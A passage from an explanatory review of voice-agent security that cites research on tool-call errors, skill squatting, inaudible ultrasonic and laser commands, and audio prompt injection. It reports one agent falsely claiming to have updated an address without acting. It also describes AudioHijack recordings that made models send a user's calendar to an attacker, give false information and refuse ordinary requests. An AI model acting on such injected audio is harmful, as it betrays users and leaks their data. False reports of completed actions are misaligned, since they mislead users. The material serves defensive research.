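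Laskar and colleagues next looked at cases where a model made the right call from text but failed on the audio. Wrong argument values were the largest group for every model, at 57% of failures for Gemini, 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. Between 26% and 37% of failures were wrong decisions about whether to use a tool, and 6% to 16% were calls to the wrong tool. The researchers concluded that better speech recognition alone may not close the gap.

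That conclusion seems right, though the breakdown probably overstates how many failures audio caused. It counts only cases that got worse, whereas SpeechEvalX also subtracted cases that got better. The models' outputs also varied somewhat from run to run, so some of these requests might also have failed on a second text attempt. The breakdown includes 229 failures in 1,878 attempts for Gemini, about 12%, but Gemini's overall score fell by only 2.6 points.

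A separate set of 300 requests tested whether the models could distinguish requests that needed a tool call from those that did not. From audio, Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the requests that needed a tool but only 43.9% of those that did not. The corresponding figures were 85.2% and 73.1% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, and 74.1% and 58.8% for Gemini. All three were therefore more likely to make a needless call than to miss a necessary one, and a needless call is the more dangerous error when the tool can spend money.

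Vague wording lowered scores more than speech did. Laskar and colleagues made the written requests vaguer, for example by replacing an airport's name with "this airport", but left enough context to work out the meaning. Qwen3-Omni's score on text fell from 62.2 to 37.6, and the score of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a text model, fell from 75.9 to 61.0. People often talk this way, so testing voice agents with carefully written requests read aloud probably underestimates how often they make mistakes.

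### The same tasks by text and by telephone

Much larger gaps appear in whole conversations. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark. A simulated customer with a synthetic voice calls to return a product, change a flight or sort out a phone plan. The agent succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the right state and the customer has heard the necessary information.

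GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. Google's voice agent completed 31% with clear American speech and 26% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions. Under the same two conditions, OpenAI's agent completed 49% and 35%, and xAI's completed 51% and 38%.

The difference between 85% and 51% does not isolate the effect of speech, because GPT-5 is a different model from the ones behind the voice agents and could reason at length before each reply. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason at length before replying, completed 54%, only three points more than the best voice agent on clear speech. The comparison by Laskar and colleagues, which kept the model the same, is better evidence of the effect of speech, although it tested single requests and so missed errors that build up over a call.

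Ray and colleagues added the difficulties one at a time to the retail tasks to see which mattered most. Accents lowered scores by an average of 10 points, interruptions and other conversational habits by 7, and noise by 4. The effects differed greatly between products. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by only one. The accents were also synthetic, so real speakers might fare better or worse.

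Two reviewers then examined 91 failed conversations. Of the 43 that failed even with clear speech, they attributed 13 to faulty reasoning by the agent and 10 to transcription errors. Of the 48 that failed only under harder conditions, they attributed 16 to faulty reasoning and 16 to transcription errors. Most of the other failures came from false statements by the agent, unanswered speech, timeouts or mistakes by the simulated customer.

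Agents most often got stuck on identity checks, because they got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out letter by letter. This is frustrating but fairly safe, because the account doesn't change. In one conversation, the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making a tool call. Xu and colleagues distinguish between choosing a tool, executing the call and verifying that the intended change happened. A customer on the phone hears only the agent's statement and would reasonably assume that all three had happened.

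Task completion is an imperfect measure of danger. An agent that refunds the wrong order and one that refunds nothing both fail, but only the first has done something the customer may need to undo. The *τ-Voice* scores from March are also becoming outdated. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark released in August, describes current voice agents as far more capable than those tested in *τ-Voice*.

### Calls made before the sentence is over

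An agent can also hear every word correctly but do the wrong thing because it acts before the speaker finishes. If someone says "send fifty dollars to Anna, no, to Maria" and the agent starts the payment after "Anna", the money goes to the wrong person.

Developers have good reason to start early because long silences make a conversation awkward. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between the end of a request and a useful answer. The delay averaged about 10 seconds for a cascade and about 4 seconds for the fastest voice model, Gemini Live 3.1.

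The test used 100 recordings of 12 real people, who spoke with the usual pauses, fillers and changes of mind. The tools were simulated. A system passed only if it made exactly the expected calls with every argument correct.

| System | Tool calls made before the speaker finished | Passed, all recordings | Passed, recordings with a self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 60% | 59% |
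| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 54% | 35% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 49% | 47% |
| Ultravox | 23.2% | 41% | 35% |
| Grok | 41.6% | 43% | 29% |
| Cascade | not reported | 45% | 18% |

Only about 20 recordings contained a self-correction, so each one changes a score in the last column by about five points. Small differences between systems therefore mean little, but the cascade's drop from 45% to 18% is hard to attribute to chance.

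In one recording, the speaker asked for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changed the request to Milan on 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.3 seconds before the speaker had finished. The cascade made its first call 1.8 seconds after the speaker finished but still used Rome, because its recogniser had finalised the first part of the sentence before the correction came. A system that waits for silence can therefore still act on the old request if an earlier stage has already finalised those words.

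A search for the wrong city does no harm, and the agent can search again, but an action that changes something is harder to undo. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that calls tools while it listens. In 70.6% of recordings where the speaker revised the request, the agent made a corrected call before the speech ended. In one case involving a shopping cart, however, a corrected search could not undo a change the agent had already made.

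*RASSG* (Hu and Wang, 2026) calls this stale execution. It occurs when a call based on an outdated argument becomes irreversible, even if the agent later makes the right call. A test that checks only the final call would count the payment to Maria as a success and miss the earlier payment to Anna.

Their system tries to keep the speed of early calls by cancelling the bad ones. It starts a call once three successive updates from the recogniser give the same argument. While the call runs, a small neural network estimates the probability *p* that the argument is wrong or that the speaker is about to change it. At the last moment when cancelling would still work, the system cancels if:

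> cost of a stale action × p > cost of cancelling + cost of lost time × (1 − p)

Suppose that cancelling and lost time each carry a penalty of 1. The system then cancels when *p* is above one third if the penalty for a stale action is 5, and when *p* is above about 2% if that penalty is 100. The same doubt about an argument can therefore be acceptable for a restaurant search but far too high for a payment.

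Hu and Wang tested their system on 1,200 synthetic recordings in which the speaker made a correction. It produced a stale action in 3.15% of cases, compared with 50% for a simpler system that started a call as soon as two recogniser updates agreed. Waiting until the end of the speech reduced the rate to 0.58% but delayed successful calls by about five seconds.

The results were much worse on the real speech from *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*. The cancelling system produced a stale action in 57% of recordings, the simpler one in 65%, and waiting until the end in 40%. Much of this happened because the small models that interpreted the speech often got the complete request wrong, not because of timing. Even among recordings that the models eventually interpreted correctly, the cancelling system left a stale action in 32%.

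Every tool in these tests was simulated, and the agent had a known period in which it could cancel. A door lock may offer no such period, and then the only protection is to wait before acting. For this reason, *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) treats sensitive calls separately and, according to Hu and Wang, holds them until confirmation.

### The car that switched off its headlights

On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co car in China hit a highway guardrail after its voice assistant switched off the headlights, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The driver had asked it to turn off the interior reading lights. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that dashcam video captured the crash and that Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co executive, confirmed the incident.

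According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the assistant apparently treated the request as one to turn off all the car's lights. When the driver then asked it to turn the headlights back on, it replied that it could not complete the operation.

Published accounts don't make clear whether the recogniser misheard the words or the matcher chose too broad a group of lights. Either way, the system got the intent right (turning something off) but the argument wrong. No stage between the transcript and the headlights blocked the command, even though it made no sense on a dark highway.

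Lynk & Co sent out a software update within about a day. Mu Jun said that drivers could now turn off a moving car's headlights only by hand, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). This is a better fix than training the assistant to recognise "reading light" more reliably, because it works whichever stage the mistake occurs in.

Owners of other Chinese electric cars then tried similar commands. Ismail reports that some models blocked a specific request to turn off the headlights but accepted a vague one to turn off all the lights. A list of forbidden requests would never be complete, like Hardy's list of forbidden file names, whereas a rule about the headlights themselves needs to cover only one action.

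Chinese regulators are moving towards such rules. City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* (2026) describes planned standards for voice control of headlights, braking and steering. Spoken commands to switch these off would either have no automatic effect while the car is moving or require a second confirmation and a physical action, such as pressing a button. A separate standard will require physical controls for 19 functions, including wipers and hazard lights, in new models from July 2027, according to The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026).

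## Requests matched to the wrong skill or tool

The Lynk & Co assistant may have transcribed the driver's request correctly and still selected the wrong lights. A matcher can make this mistake even when the recording is clear, because it only compares the sentence with the actions available to it. When outside developers supply those actions, the matcher also has to select which developer's software handles the request.

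### Why a classifier rarely picks nothing

An intent classifier learns from example sentences for each action. It gives a new sentence a raw score for every intent it knows, then ranks the intents. Many classifiers turn these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

> probability of an intent = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all known intents

Suppose a home assistant has three intents (unlocking a door, locking a door and turning on a light) and someone says "the front door needs painting". The raw scores are 2 for unlocking and 0 for each of the others, so softmax gives unlocking a probability of 79%. If every score were five points lower because the sentence fit all three intents poorly, the probability would still be 79%, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The three probabilities must also add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none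 of these". A threshold of 60% would therefore accept this sentence as a request to unlock the door.

Researchers call requests that a system does not support "out-of-scope". Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, introduced a test now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, from banking to cooking, and 1,200 requests that fit none of them. Out-of-scope requests can closely resemble supported ones. For example, texting your mother is supported, but creating a contact for her is not. About 31% of the requests that paid workers wrote to be out-of-scope turned out to be in scope.

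The researchers tried three ways to catch these requests. One adds a 151st intent, trained on examples of unsupported requests. Another rejects any request whose best score falls below a threshold. The third uses a separate classifier to decide whether a request is supported before the main classifier chooses an intent. The table shows the results for BERT, which was more accurate on supported requests than the other models they tested.

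| Method | Supported requests matched correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra intent | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate first classifier, with more out-of-scope examples | 96.0% | 40.4% |

About half of the unsupported requests still triggered some action, even though the middle column alone makes the problem look nearly solved. The system that caught the most unsupported requests caught 66% of them, but it matched fewer supported requests correctly (91%). A stricter threshold would have caught more. Larson and colleagues chose theirs using 3,000 supported requests and only 100 unsupported ones, which probably favoured accepting requests.

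Newer language models do much better. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports that a Claude model caught 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. The two were about equally accurate on supported requests. The published F1 scores imply that about 16% of the requests Claude rejected were valid, compared with about 2% for RoBERTa. For privileged actions, more wrong rejections are a good trade for fewer wrong matches, because a wrongly rejected user can ask again. But Claude still matched about one in seven unsupported requests to an intent.

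*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) tested language models on group conversations. On one of its two datasets, every model was better at spotting out-of-scope requests when it had fewer intents to choose from. An assistant with hundreds of actions may therefore be worse at recognising that none of them fits a request.

These tests use ordinary requests, but an attacker can look for unusual ones. In *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, Bispham (2020) hid commands to Alexa in utterances that people took to be about something else. Bispham argues that assistants respond as flexibly as possible to make conversation easy, and that this conflicts with the security principle of distrusting user input.

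### How an assistant chooses a skill

On Amazon's Alexa, a "skill" is a service that an outside developer adds, such as one for checking a bank balance or ordering a taxi. Zhang, Mi and colleagues, in *Dangerous Skills*, describe two ways of starting one. A user can ask for a skill by name, or can make a request without naming one, such as asking whether it will rain tomorrow, and let the assistant choose a suitable skill.

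The developer registers a name and sample sentences for each thing the skill can do. The skill runs on the developer's server, and Amazon sends it the text of the user's request. Until April 2017, users had to enable a skill before using it. Amazon then let Alexa open skills they had never enabled, so a newly published skill could receive requests from people who had never heard of it.

Amazon did not require Alexa skills to have unique names. Zhang, Mi and colleagues found 66 skills with the same name, all offering facts about cats, and could not work out how Alexa chose among them. When a request matched several different names, Alexa picked the longest match. Google barred exact duplicates but allowed names that sounded alike.

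In practice, a skill's spoken name was the only evidence of which company it belonged to. Skills had no equivalent of the certificate that a browser can check for a website.

### Skills with confusable names

Two research groups independently studied what happens when someone exploits this. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) first measured which words Alexa misheard in a consistent way. They played Alexa 11,460 recordings of single words, 50 times each. The recordings covered 188 words, spoken by 60 people from six regions of the United States. Alexa transcribed 68.9% of them correctly. It got 24 of the words wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way.

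Attackers can exploit consistent errors because they are predictable. The researchers identified likely confusions from half of the speakers, built 27 pairs of test skills, and tried them with recordings of the other half. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the pairs, and more than half the time for 18 of them. The tests ran in a private developer environment, so no customer encountered these skills.

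Some confusions mainly affected people from one region or of one gender. In 18 of 23 tests aimed at such a group, the wrong skill opened significantly more often for that group than for speakers in general. An attacker could therefore target people whose accents the recogniser handles badly.

Better speech recognition would remove only some of these errors. A third of the 24 words were confused with words that sound identical, so even a recogniser that captured every sound perfectly would have to guess which of the two names the user meant.

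Kumar and colleagues also found 381 pairs of confusable names among skills already in Amazon's store, but no clear evidence that anyone had chosen the names maliciously. One customer who wanted facts about a rock band complained of hearing facts about fish. The paper also estimates that an attacker could imitate 72.5% of skills. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the estimate comes from a model of confusable sounds whose predictions were right for only 28.8% of the new words tested.

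Zhang, Mi and colleagues studied how people phrase requests as well as how assistants hear them. In their survey of 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, 28% said they had opened a skill they did not want. Many also added polite or natural-sounding words around a skill's name. When the researchers made test skills whose names included some of those extra words, Alexa opened 37 of 40 instead of the intended skill. Google's assistant opened 10 of 40, but its protection relied on filtering certain words, which the researchers easily bypassed.

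In these cases, the assistant could recognise every word correctly and still send the request to the wrong developer, because it favoured the longest match.

The group also ran a live test on Amazon's store. They published four harmless skills with names close to that of a popular skill that plays sounds for sleeping, and a fifth with an unrelated name as a control. Over three weeks, the busiest imitation had 325 users and the control had 200. User numbers alone prove little, because people might have found one name more appealing, but users' behavior is stronger evidence that some reached the imitation by mistake. They quit the busiest imitation immediately 0.61 times per user, compared with 0.06 for the control, and made about twice as many requests that it did not recognize. More than a fifth of the unrecognized requests to the imitations were for sounds that only the popular skill offered.

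If a voice assistant opens a fake banking skill by mistake, the attacker still has to persuade the user to say something valuable, such as a password, to get into the bank account. A mismatch can also do harm by leaving the requested action undone, such as when a request to close a garage door goes to the wrong skill and the door stays open.

### Skills that pretend to be something else

Zhang, Mi and colleagues describe a second attack, voice masquerading, which starts once a skill is running. The assistant passes most of what the user says to that skill, including requests meant for the assistant itself. A malicious skill could pretend to hand control to another skill, or say goodbye and keep listening.

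Users sometimes give a running skill commands meant for the assistant, which a malicious skill could exploit. Nearly half of survey respondents had tried to open another skill or change the volume while a skill was running. To tell whether a skill had finished, 78% relied mainly on what it said or on silence, and the rest looked at the device's light. Of 9,582 real requests to the researchers' live skills, 52 were attempts to switch to another skill and 485 were attempts to stop. Some users asked these sleep-sound skills to turn off the television. The researchers' skills did not exploit any of these requests, so the counts show opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks.

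The group built a detector that compares each request with known system commands and with the current skill's purpose. It flagged 341 of the real requests as attempts to talk to something other than the current skill, and 326 of those flags were correct. The researchers did not know how many attempts it missed, which matters more for security.

The researchers reported both attacks to Amazon and Google in February 2018, and both companies acknowledged that the problems were new and serious. Three months later, according to the researchers, Amazon still could not stop the naming attack and had only limited protection against masquerading. Store review had also done little to help, since Amazon had approved all five skills the group submitted and Google had approved the one it received.

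*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a later analysis of 90,194 skills, found that the review process remained weak. A developer could publish under any company's name. The developer could also change the code behind a skill after approval, because that code ran on a server outside Amazon's control.

### When the user says it slightly wrong

People also misspeak. In *Life after Speech Recognition*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that most people make between 7 and 22 slips of the tongue a day. They wanted to know how often requests failed because of the speech recogniser and how often because of the stage that interprets the text.

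Researchers asked volunteers to repeat commands for 30 Alexa skills from memory. Of 312 usable recordings, 119 did not produce the intended result. The researchers had people transcribe these failed commands, turned the transcripts they agreed on into clear synthetic speech, and played it to Alexa. Of the 109 commands they could test, 84 still failed, even though Alexa's records showed that it had now recognized the words correctly.

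The researchers mainly blame the intent classifier, which seems a little harsh because many volunteers had said the wrong thing, for example by mixing up two words in a skill's name. A matcher that accepted every such slip would also be easier to fool. Still, the test shows that perfect transcripts would have fixed only about a quarter of these failures.

The group then built LipFuzzer, a program that takes a correct command and generates versions that people might say by mistake. It bases these on common errors in pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar, and prioritizes the more likely ones. They ran it on 32,892 Alexa skills and 2,328 Google ones.

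LipFuzzer found possible problem phrases for 26,790 of the Alexa skills and 2,295 of the Google ones. The researchers tested a sample on real devices and confirmed a problem for 71.5% of the Alexa sample and 29.5% of the Google one. If the Alexa sample was typical, about 19,000 Alexa skills had at least one plausible slip that the assistant handled wrongly.

The researchers counted a skill as vulnerable if the slip failed to open it, even when Alexa only replied that it could not find the skill. That reply is safe for the user. An attacker might be able to register a skill to catch the phrase, but in most cases nobody had. These numbers are therefore better evidence of how many opportunities an attacker would have than of how often people reached the wrong skill.

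### SkillFence

When a request is ambiguous, a defence has to work out which skill the user meant. In *SkillFence*, Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) found useful evidence in users' web browsing and phone apps. Someone who regularly visits a company's website, or has its app, probably wants that company's skill.

SkillFence is a browser extension that reads the user's browsing history and list of Android apps to find companies that offer skills. It checks whether the company's website links to the skill's page in Amazon's store, instead of relying on the skill's own description. It then enables that skill on the user's account and disables others with similar-sounding names. The matching runs on the user's computer, so the browsing history stays there.

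The researchers tested this on Alexa with confusable pairs from the store. They also collected data from 116 Alexa users and tested the skills those people used.

| Test | Correct skill opened, before and after | Wrong skill opened, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Similar names, synthetic speech (106 trials) | 62 → 96 | 30 → 0 |
| Similar names, recorded human speech (48 trials) | 25 → 46 | 13 → 0 |
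| Skills the 116 people used | 194 → 251 | 23 → 6 |

The first two rows assume that SkillFence has already identified the skill the user wants, and they show that fixing the choice in advance works very well. The last row also includes the harder task of finding that skill. Four of the six remaining errors occurred because the company's website had no link to its skill, and two because the user's history contained no sign of the company.

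SkillFence disabled 9.2% of the skills that people needed and left enabled 19.8% of the similar-sounding skills that it should have disabled. Setup took about an hour, mostly because the extension had to change skills one at a time without triggering Amazon's bot protection. Users also have to let it read their browsing history.

Missing links are probably a bigger obstacle for SkillFence than the setup time. Hooda and colleagues found a suitable link for only 474 of the 3,659 skills that connect to a user's account. The 116 users had 162 relevant skills between them, and 72 of those lacked a link, so the researchers checked those 72 by hand and added them. SkillFence would have protected fewer people without this manual work. Companies could easily fix the problem by adding one link to their websites, and at least one did so after the researchers asked.

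The same paper shows why a store cannot rely on checking names. The researchers submitted a skill that imitated Fitbit's and copied the web addresses from Fitbit's listing. Amazon's reviewers once told them the skill did not work, because the spoken command had opened Fitbit's skill instead. On a later attempt, the command opened the imitation, and Amazon approved it. The researchers never released it to customers. Banning similar names would also cause problems, because 7,656 skills already shared a name with at least one other, which can happen for innocent reasons.

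### From skill names to tool descriptions

A language model agent chooses a tool by comparing the request with the tools' names and descriptions. This is much more flexible than using a trained classifier. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, a RoBERTa classifier scored 96.8% on the app it was trained for and 0% on a second app, because it could not output labels that were missing from its training. The language model read each app's list of labels and scored about 94% on both.

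A developer can add a tool to an agent just by describing it, so whoever writes the description has some influence over when the agent chooses the tool. The developer of a skill had only a short name and some sample sentences to attract requests, but a tool's description can be a whole paragraph that exaggerates what the tool does. It can also contain instructions to the model, which is a form of prompt injection.

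When an agent chooses tools by their descriptions, the risk of a mismatch shifts from names that sound alike towards descriptions with similar meanings. Two honest developers might both describe their tools as the way to "send money to a contact", leaving the agent little basis for choosing between them. The choice might matter a great deal to the user if one tool draws on a joint account or charges a fee.

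A wrong choice can also do harm sooner when an agent makes it. A fake voice skill had to talk the user into giving up information, but an agent usually fills in a tool's arguments itself, from the conversation or from memory. The wrong tool might therefore receive an address or account number without the user saying anything more.

The skill studies suggest that a curated registry, in which someone reviews each tool before agents can use it, would only partly protect agents, although none of the studies tested language-model agents. Review can remove obvious imitations, but Amazon's reviewers approved several convincing ones. If a tool runs on its developer's server, its behaviour can also change after approval, as a skill's could.

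Another defence is to pin tools, which means fixing in advance which ones an agent may use for a given job. SkillFence did something close to this when it enabled one skill and disabled similar ones, and Alexa never opened the wrong skill in the 154 controlled trials. A short list of pinned tools may also help a model detect when none of them fits the request. But pinning depends on choosing the right tool in the first place, and SkillFence's missing links show how hard it can be to establish who made a skill. Pinning a tool's description also doesn't protect against later changes to its code on a remote server.

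Separating tool selection from permission protects the user even when the agent chooses the wrong tool. The agent only proposes a tool, and another component decides whether that tool may spend money or unlock a door. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of audio agents that protecting one stage does not necessarily secure the whole path from sound to action. For instance, a registry check can confirm that a payment tool is genuine, but not that the user wanted to pay anyone.

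Developers of agent tools have much the same incentives as developers had in the skill stores. They want requests, and they write the text used to match requests to their software. Users often cannot see whose software was chosen. In 2018, people who asked Alexa for a skill had little way of knowing whose software was answering. Today, a user who asks an agent to pay a bill may see only a message saying that it has been paid.

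## Audio that machines obey and people do not notice

A fake skill can only intercept a request that someone makes. In the attacks described here, the attacker also supplies the request, using audio that a device processes as speech without people nearby noticing the command. They may hear nothing, a burst of static, or music with a slight echo.

These attacks work because microphones and speech software respond to signals that people cannot hear, or do not hear as words. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) expected attackers to keep an advantage "so long as humans and machines process speech dissimilarly". Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but it still processes speech differently from people.

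Hidden audio commands can arise in three places. A microphone can turn ultrasound, vibration or even light into the same kind of electrical signal that speech produces. A speech recogniser can find words in sound that people take for noise. An audio language model can treat a recording it was only supposed to analyse as instructions from the user. A fix in one place usually does not protect the others. For example, a microphone that blocks ultrasound does not stop a command hidden in an altered music file.

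### Signals that only the microphone picks up

People hear sounds up to about 20 kHz, and often less as they age. Most phone microphones also respond to higher sounds, although recording speech does not require it. They distort these sounds slightly, which can leave a trace in the frequency range of ordinary speech. An inaudible command can therefore look much like a spoken one when it reaches the recogniser, and even a recogniser that works perfectly will transcribe it.

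*DolphinAttack* (2017) demonstrated this on 16 consumer devices, including phones, laptops, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. The researchers tried to wake each device that had a wake word and then give it a command. They counted a command as successful only if the device recognised every word, and they succeeded on nearly all the devices. On the Echo, the test command was to open the back door.

The attacker needed an ultrasonic speaker close to the device. The greatest working distance was 175 centimetres for an old iPhone and 165 for the Echo, but only 10 for the car and 6 for one Android phone. A portable version made from a phone and cheap parts reached 27 centimetres. An Apple Watch accepted a short wake phrase 90% of the time in simulated street noise, but its success rate on a longer command fell from 100% in an office to 30% in the street noise.

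The attack's success depended mainly on the microphone and its surrounding circuits, less on the speech recogniser. Two phones of the same model gave similar results, so an attacker could buy the same model as the victim's and practise on it.

One phone, the iPhone 6 Plus, did not recognise the inaudible commands, and the wake phrase worked only from 2 centimetres away. Ordinary phone hardware can therefore block most of the attack. However, the newer iPhone 7 Plus accepted commands from 18 centimetres, so the older phone's resistance was probably a lucky result of its parts.

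Manufacturers had not closed this gap by 2025. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got inaudible commands into six phones, including an iPhone 13 and a Samsung S24, by sending ultrasound through a table instead of the air. Objects on the table can block airborne ultrasound, but they barely affected vibrations travelling through the tabletop.

This attack requires more preparation, because the attacker must first hide a small device under the table and obtain a recording of the owner's voice. Liu and colleagues used such recordings to clone the voice and get past the phones' voice checks. The median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for commands such as turning on the camera. All commands worked at distances up to 55 centimetres, and half still worked at 113 to 158 centimetres, depending on the table's material. In the loudest background noise, success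 at 50 centimetres fell from 100% to 82%.

An attacker could use this against a particular person who always works at the same desk, but it would be a poor way to attack thousands of strangers.

Light can also carry a command. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at a device's microphone, which responded as if it had picked up sound. Liu and colleagues give the range as 110 metres, by far the longest of the attacks they compare. The attacker needs expensive equipment and a clear line of sight to the microphone, so moving a smart speaker away from the window would probably protect most homes.

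The table below uses the ranges that Liu and colleagues report. These ranges come from different devices and tests, so the comparison is only rough.

| Route to the microphone | Greatest range reported | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | About 6 cm | The attacker's equipment must almost touch the device |
| Ultrasound through a table | 1.6 m | The attacker must attach a device to the same table |
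| Ultrasound through air | 1.75 to 7.6 m, depending on the system | Objects in between can block it |
| Laser | 110 m | The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone |

Liu and colleagues also built a defence in which the phone continuously plays a high-pitched signal. The signal garbles inaudible commands as the microphone picks them up but leaves ordinary speech intact. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts to wake a phone from 50 centimetres away with any of three ultrasonic attacks, including *DolphinAttack*. It did not interfere with the assistant in a separate test of 100 ordinary wake commands.

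This defence can stop the command before the phone acts on it. Liu and colleagues point out that a detector may raise the alarm too late, and that switching off the microphone also blocks the owner's commands. But they did not test an attacker who knew about the protective signal and designed a command to survive it. The signal is also slightly below 20 kHz, where some young children may hear it, and it would not stop commands sent by laser.

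### Words that people hear as noise

Carlini and colleagues played audible sounds through ordinary loudspeakers. They distorted spoken commands until people had trouble understanding them but a speech recogniser could still transcribe them.

The first test assumed an attacker who knew nothing about how Google's recogniser worked but could try recordings on it. Loudspeakers about three metres from two phones played the commands over background noise. The phones correctly interpreted 60% of the distorted commands, compared with 85% of the normal ones. The attack failed beyond 3.5 metres.

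When the audio was distorted, online workers understood 22% of the wake phrases, 24% of the commands to turn on flight mode and 94% of the commands to call the emergency services. The emergency command may be so familiar that people can recognise it even when it is heavily distorted. An attacker therefore cannot assume that a method that hides one command will hide another.

The second attack assumed complete knowledge of Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser. Sphinx recognised the hidden command 82 times out of 100, although the loudspeaker was only half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room. When people tried to transcribe the hidden commands, only one of 377 attempts captured the meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. The transcribers could replay the recordings and earned a bonus for correct answers, so somebody who heard the sound once at home would probably understand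 even less.

In another test, the researchers placed a hidden command between two normal sentences. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, and most seem to have taken it for noise.

A loud burst of noise might still make somebody suspicious. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* describes a quieter method that Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018. They could make a recogniser output any text they chose by adding barely noticeable noise to a recording.

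Small changes like these are easier to use in a file than across a room, because room echoes, the loudspeaker and the microphone all alter the sound before it reaches the recogniser. Researchers have since designed attacks that allow for this, but Wang and colleagues found that the attacks' success depends heavily on the room, the device and the distance. They also found that studies test these conditions so differently that their results are hard to compare. Saving the recording in a compressed format is not a dependable defence, because some altered audio still works after compression.

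### A speaker that answers itself

Attackers can use the victim's own loudspeaker instead of bringing one into the home. In *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella showed that an Amazon Echo would act on commands in audio it was playing itself. They used this to control household appliances, buy things and change calendar entries. The attacker first needed a way to make the Echo play the audio, such as a Bluetooth connection or a malicious skill. Amazon said it had fixed a problem that let a skill wake the device remotely.

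These commands were ordinary speech that someone in the room could hear, so the attack works best when nobody is home. A device has access to the audio it sends to its speaker and can, in principle, subtract it from the microphone's input. But Schönherr and colleagues found that an early Echo used a lower wake-word threshold during playback, which may make it easier for such a device to wake itself.

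### Recordings that instruct the model

An audio language model may receive a recording with a user's request. Someone might upload a recording of a meeting and ask for a summary, or ask what song is playing in a video. Prompt injection by sound occurs when the model follows instructions hidden in the recording.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called AudioHijack on 13 openly available models. The attacker alters a recording without knowing what the user will ask about it. The altered recording makes the model write an instruction into its answer and then treat that instruction as the user's.

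The researchers tested six kinds of misbehaviour, such as refusing ordinary requests, giving false information, sending malicious links and using tools without permission. They tested each altered recording on 100 user requests they had not used to prepare it. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 79% to 96% across the six kinds. SpeechGPT, an older model, was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42% on the tests that did not involve tools.

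Three of the models could use tools. Altered recordings made them search the web for sensitive terms, download a file from the attacker's site, or read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. The calendar attack succeeded 95% and 83% of the time on two of the models, but only 59% of the time on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, because it often prompted the user to confirm before sending the email.

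Chen and colleagues then tried the recordings on three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI.

| What the altered recording caused | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral AI) | Voxtral Small (Mistral AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Sending a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Refusing an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
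| Claiming it could not hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Taking on a different identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |

These results show that the attack can work on commercial services, but only if the attacker has the internal details of the target model or a closely related one. The researchers prepared their recordings on models that Microsoft and Mistral had published, which were similar enough to the companies' commercial agents for the attack to transfer. Voxtral Small was the hardest of the three to control, probably because the researchers prepared its recordings on Voxtral Mini, which processes sound in the same way but uses a different language model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly between unrelated families of models, so their results do not show that it would work on a model whose developer has released nothing similar.

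The researchers also sent the audio directly to the services as data rather than playing it across a room to a phone or smart speaker, so *DolphinAttack* and *Hidden Voice Commands* are better evidence about physical devices. But many agents receive audio as files or streams. An attacker could post an altered video, speak in an online meeting that an assistant is transcribing, or send a voice message to an agent that opens messages automatically.

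For the commercial tests, the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on their own copies of the models. The 58%, 65% and 41% therefore measure how often such a recording also worked on the commercial agent. This selection seems fair, because a real attacker could choose recordings the same way. However, the agents were simple and used tools the researchers had defined. A finished product might have other checks or give the agent more dangerous tools.

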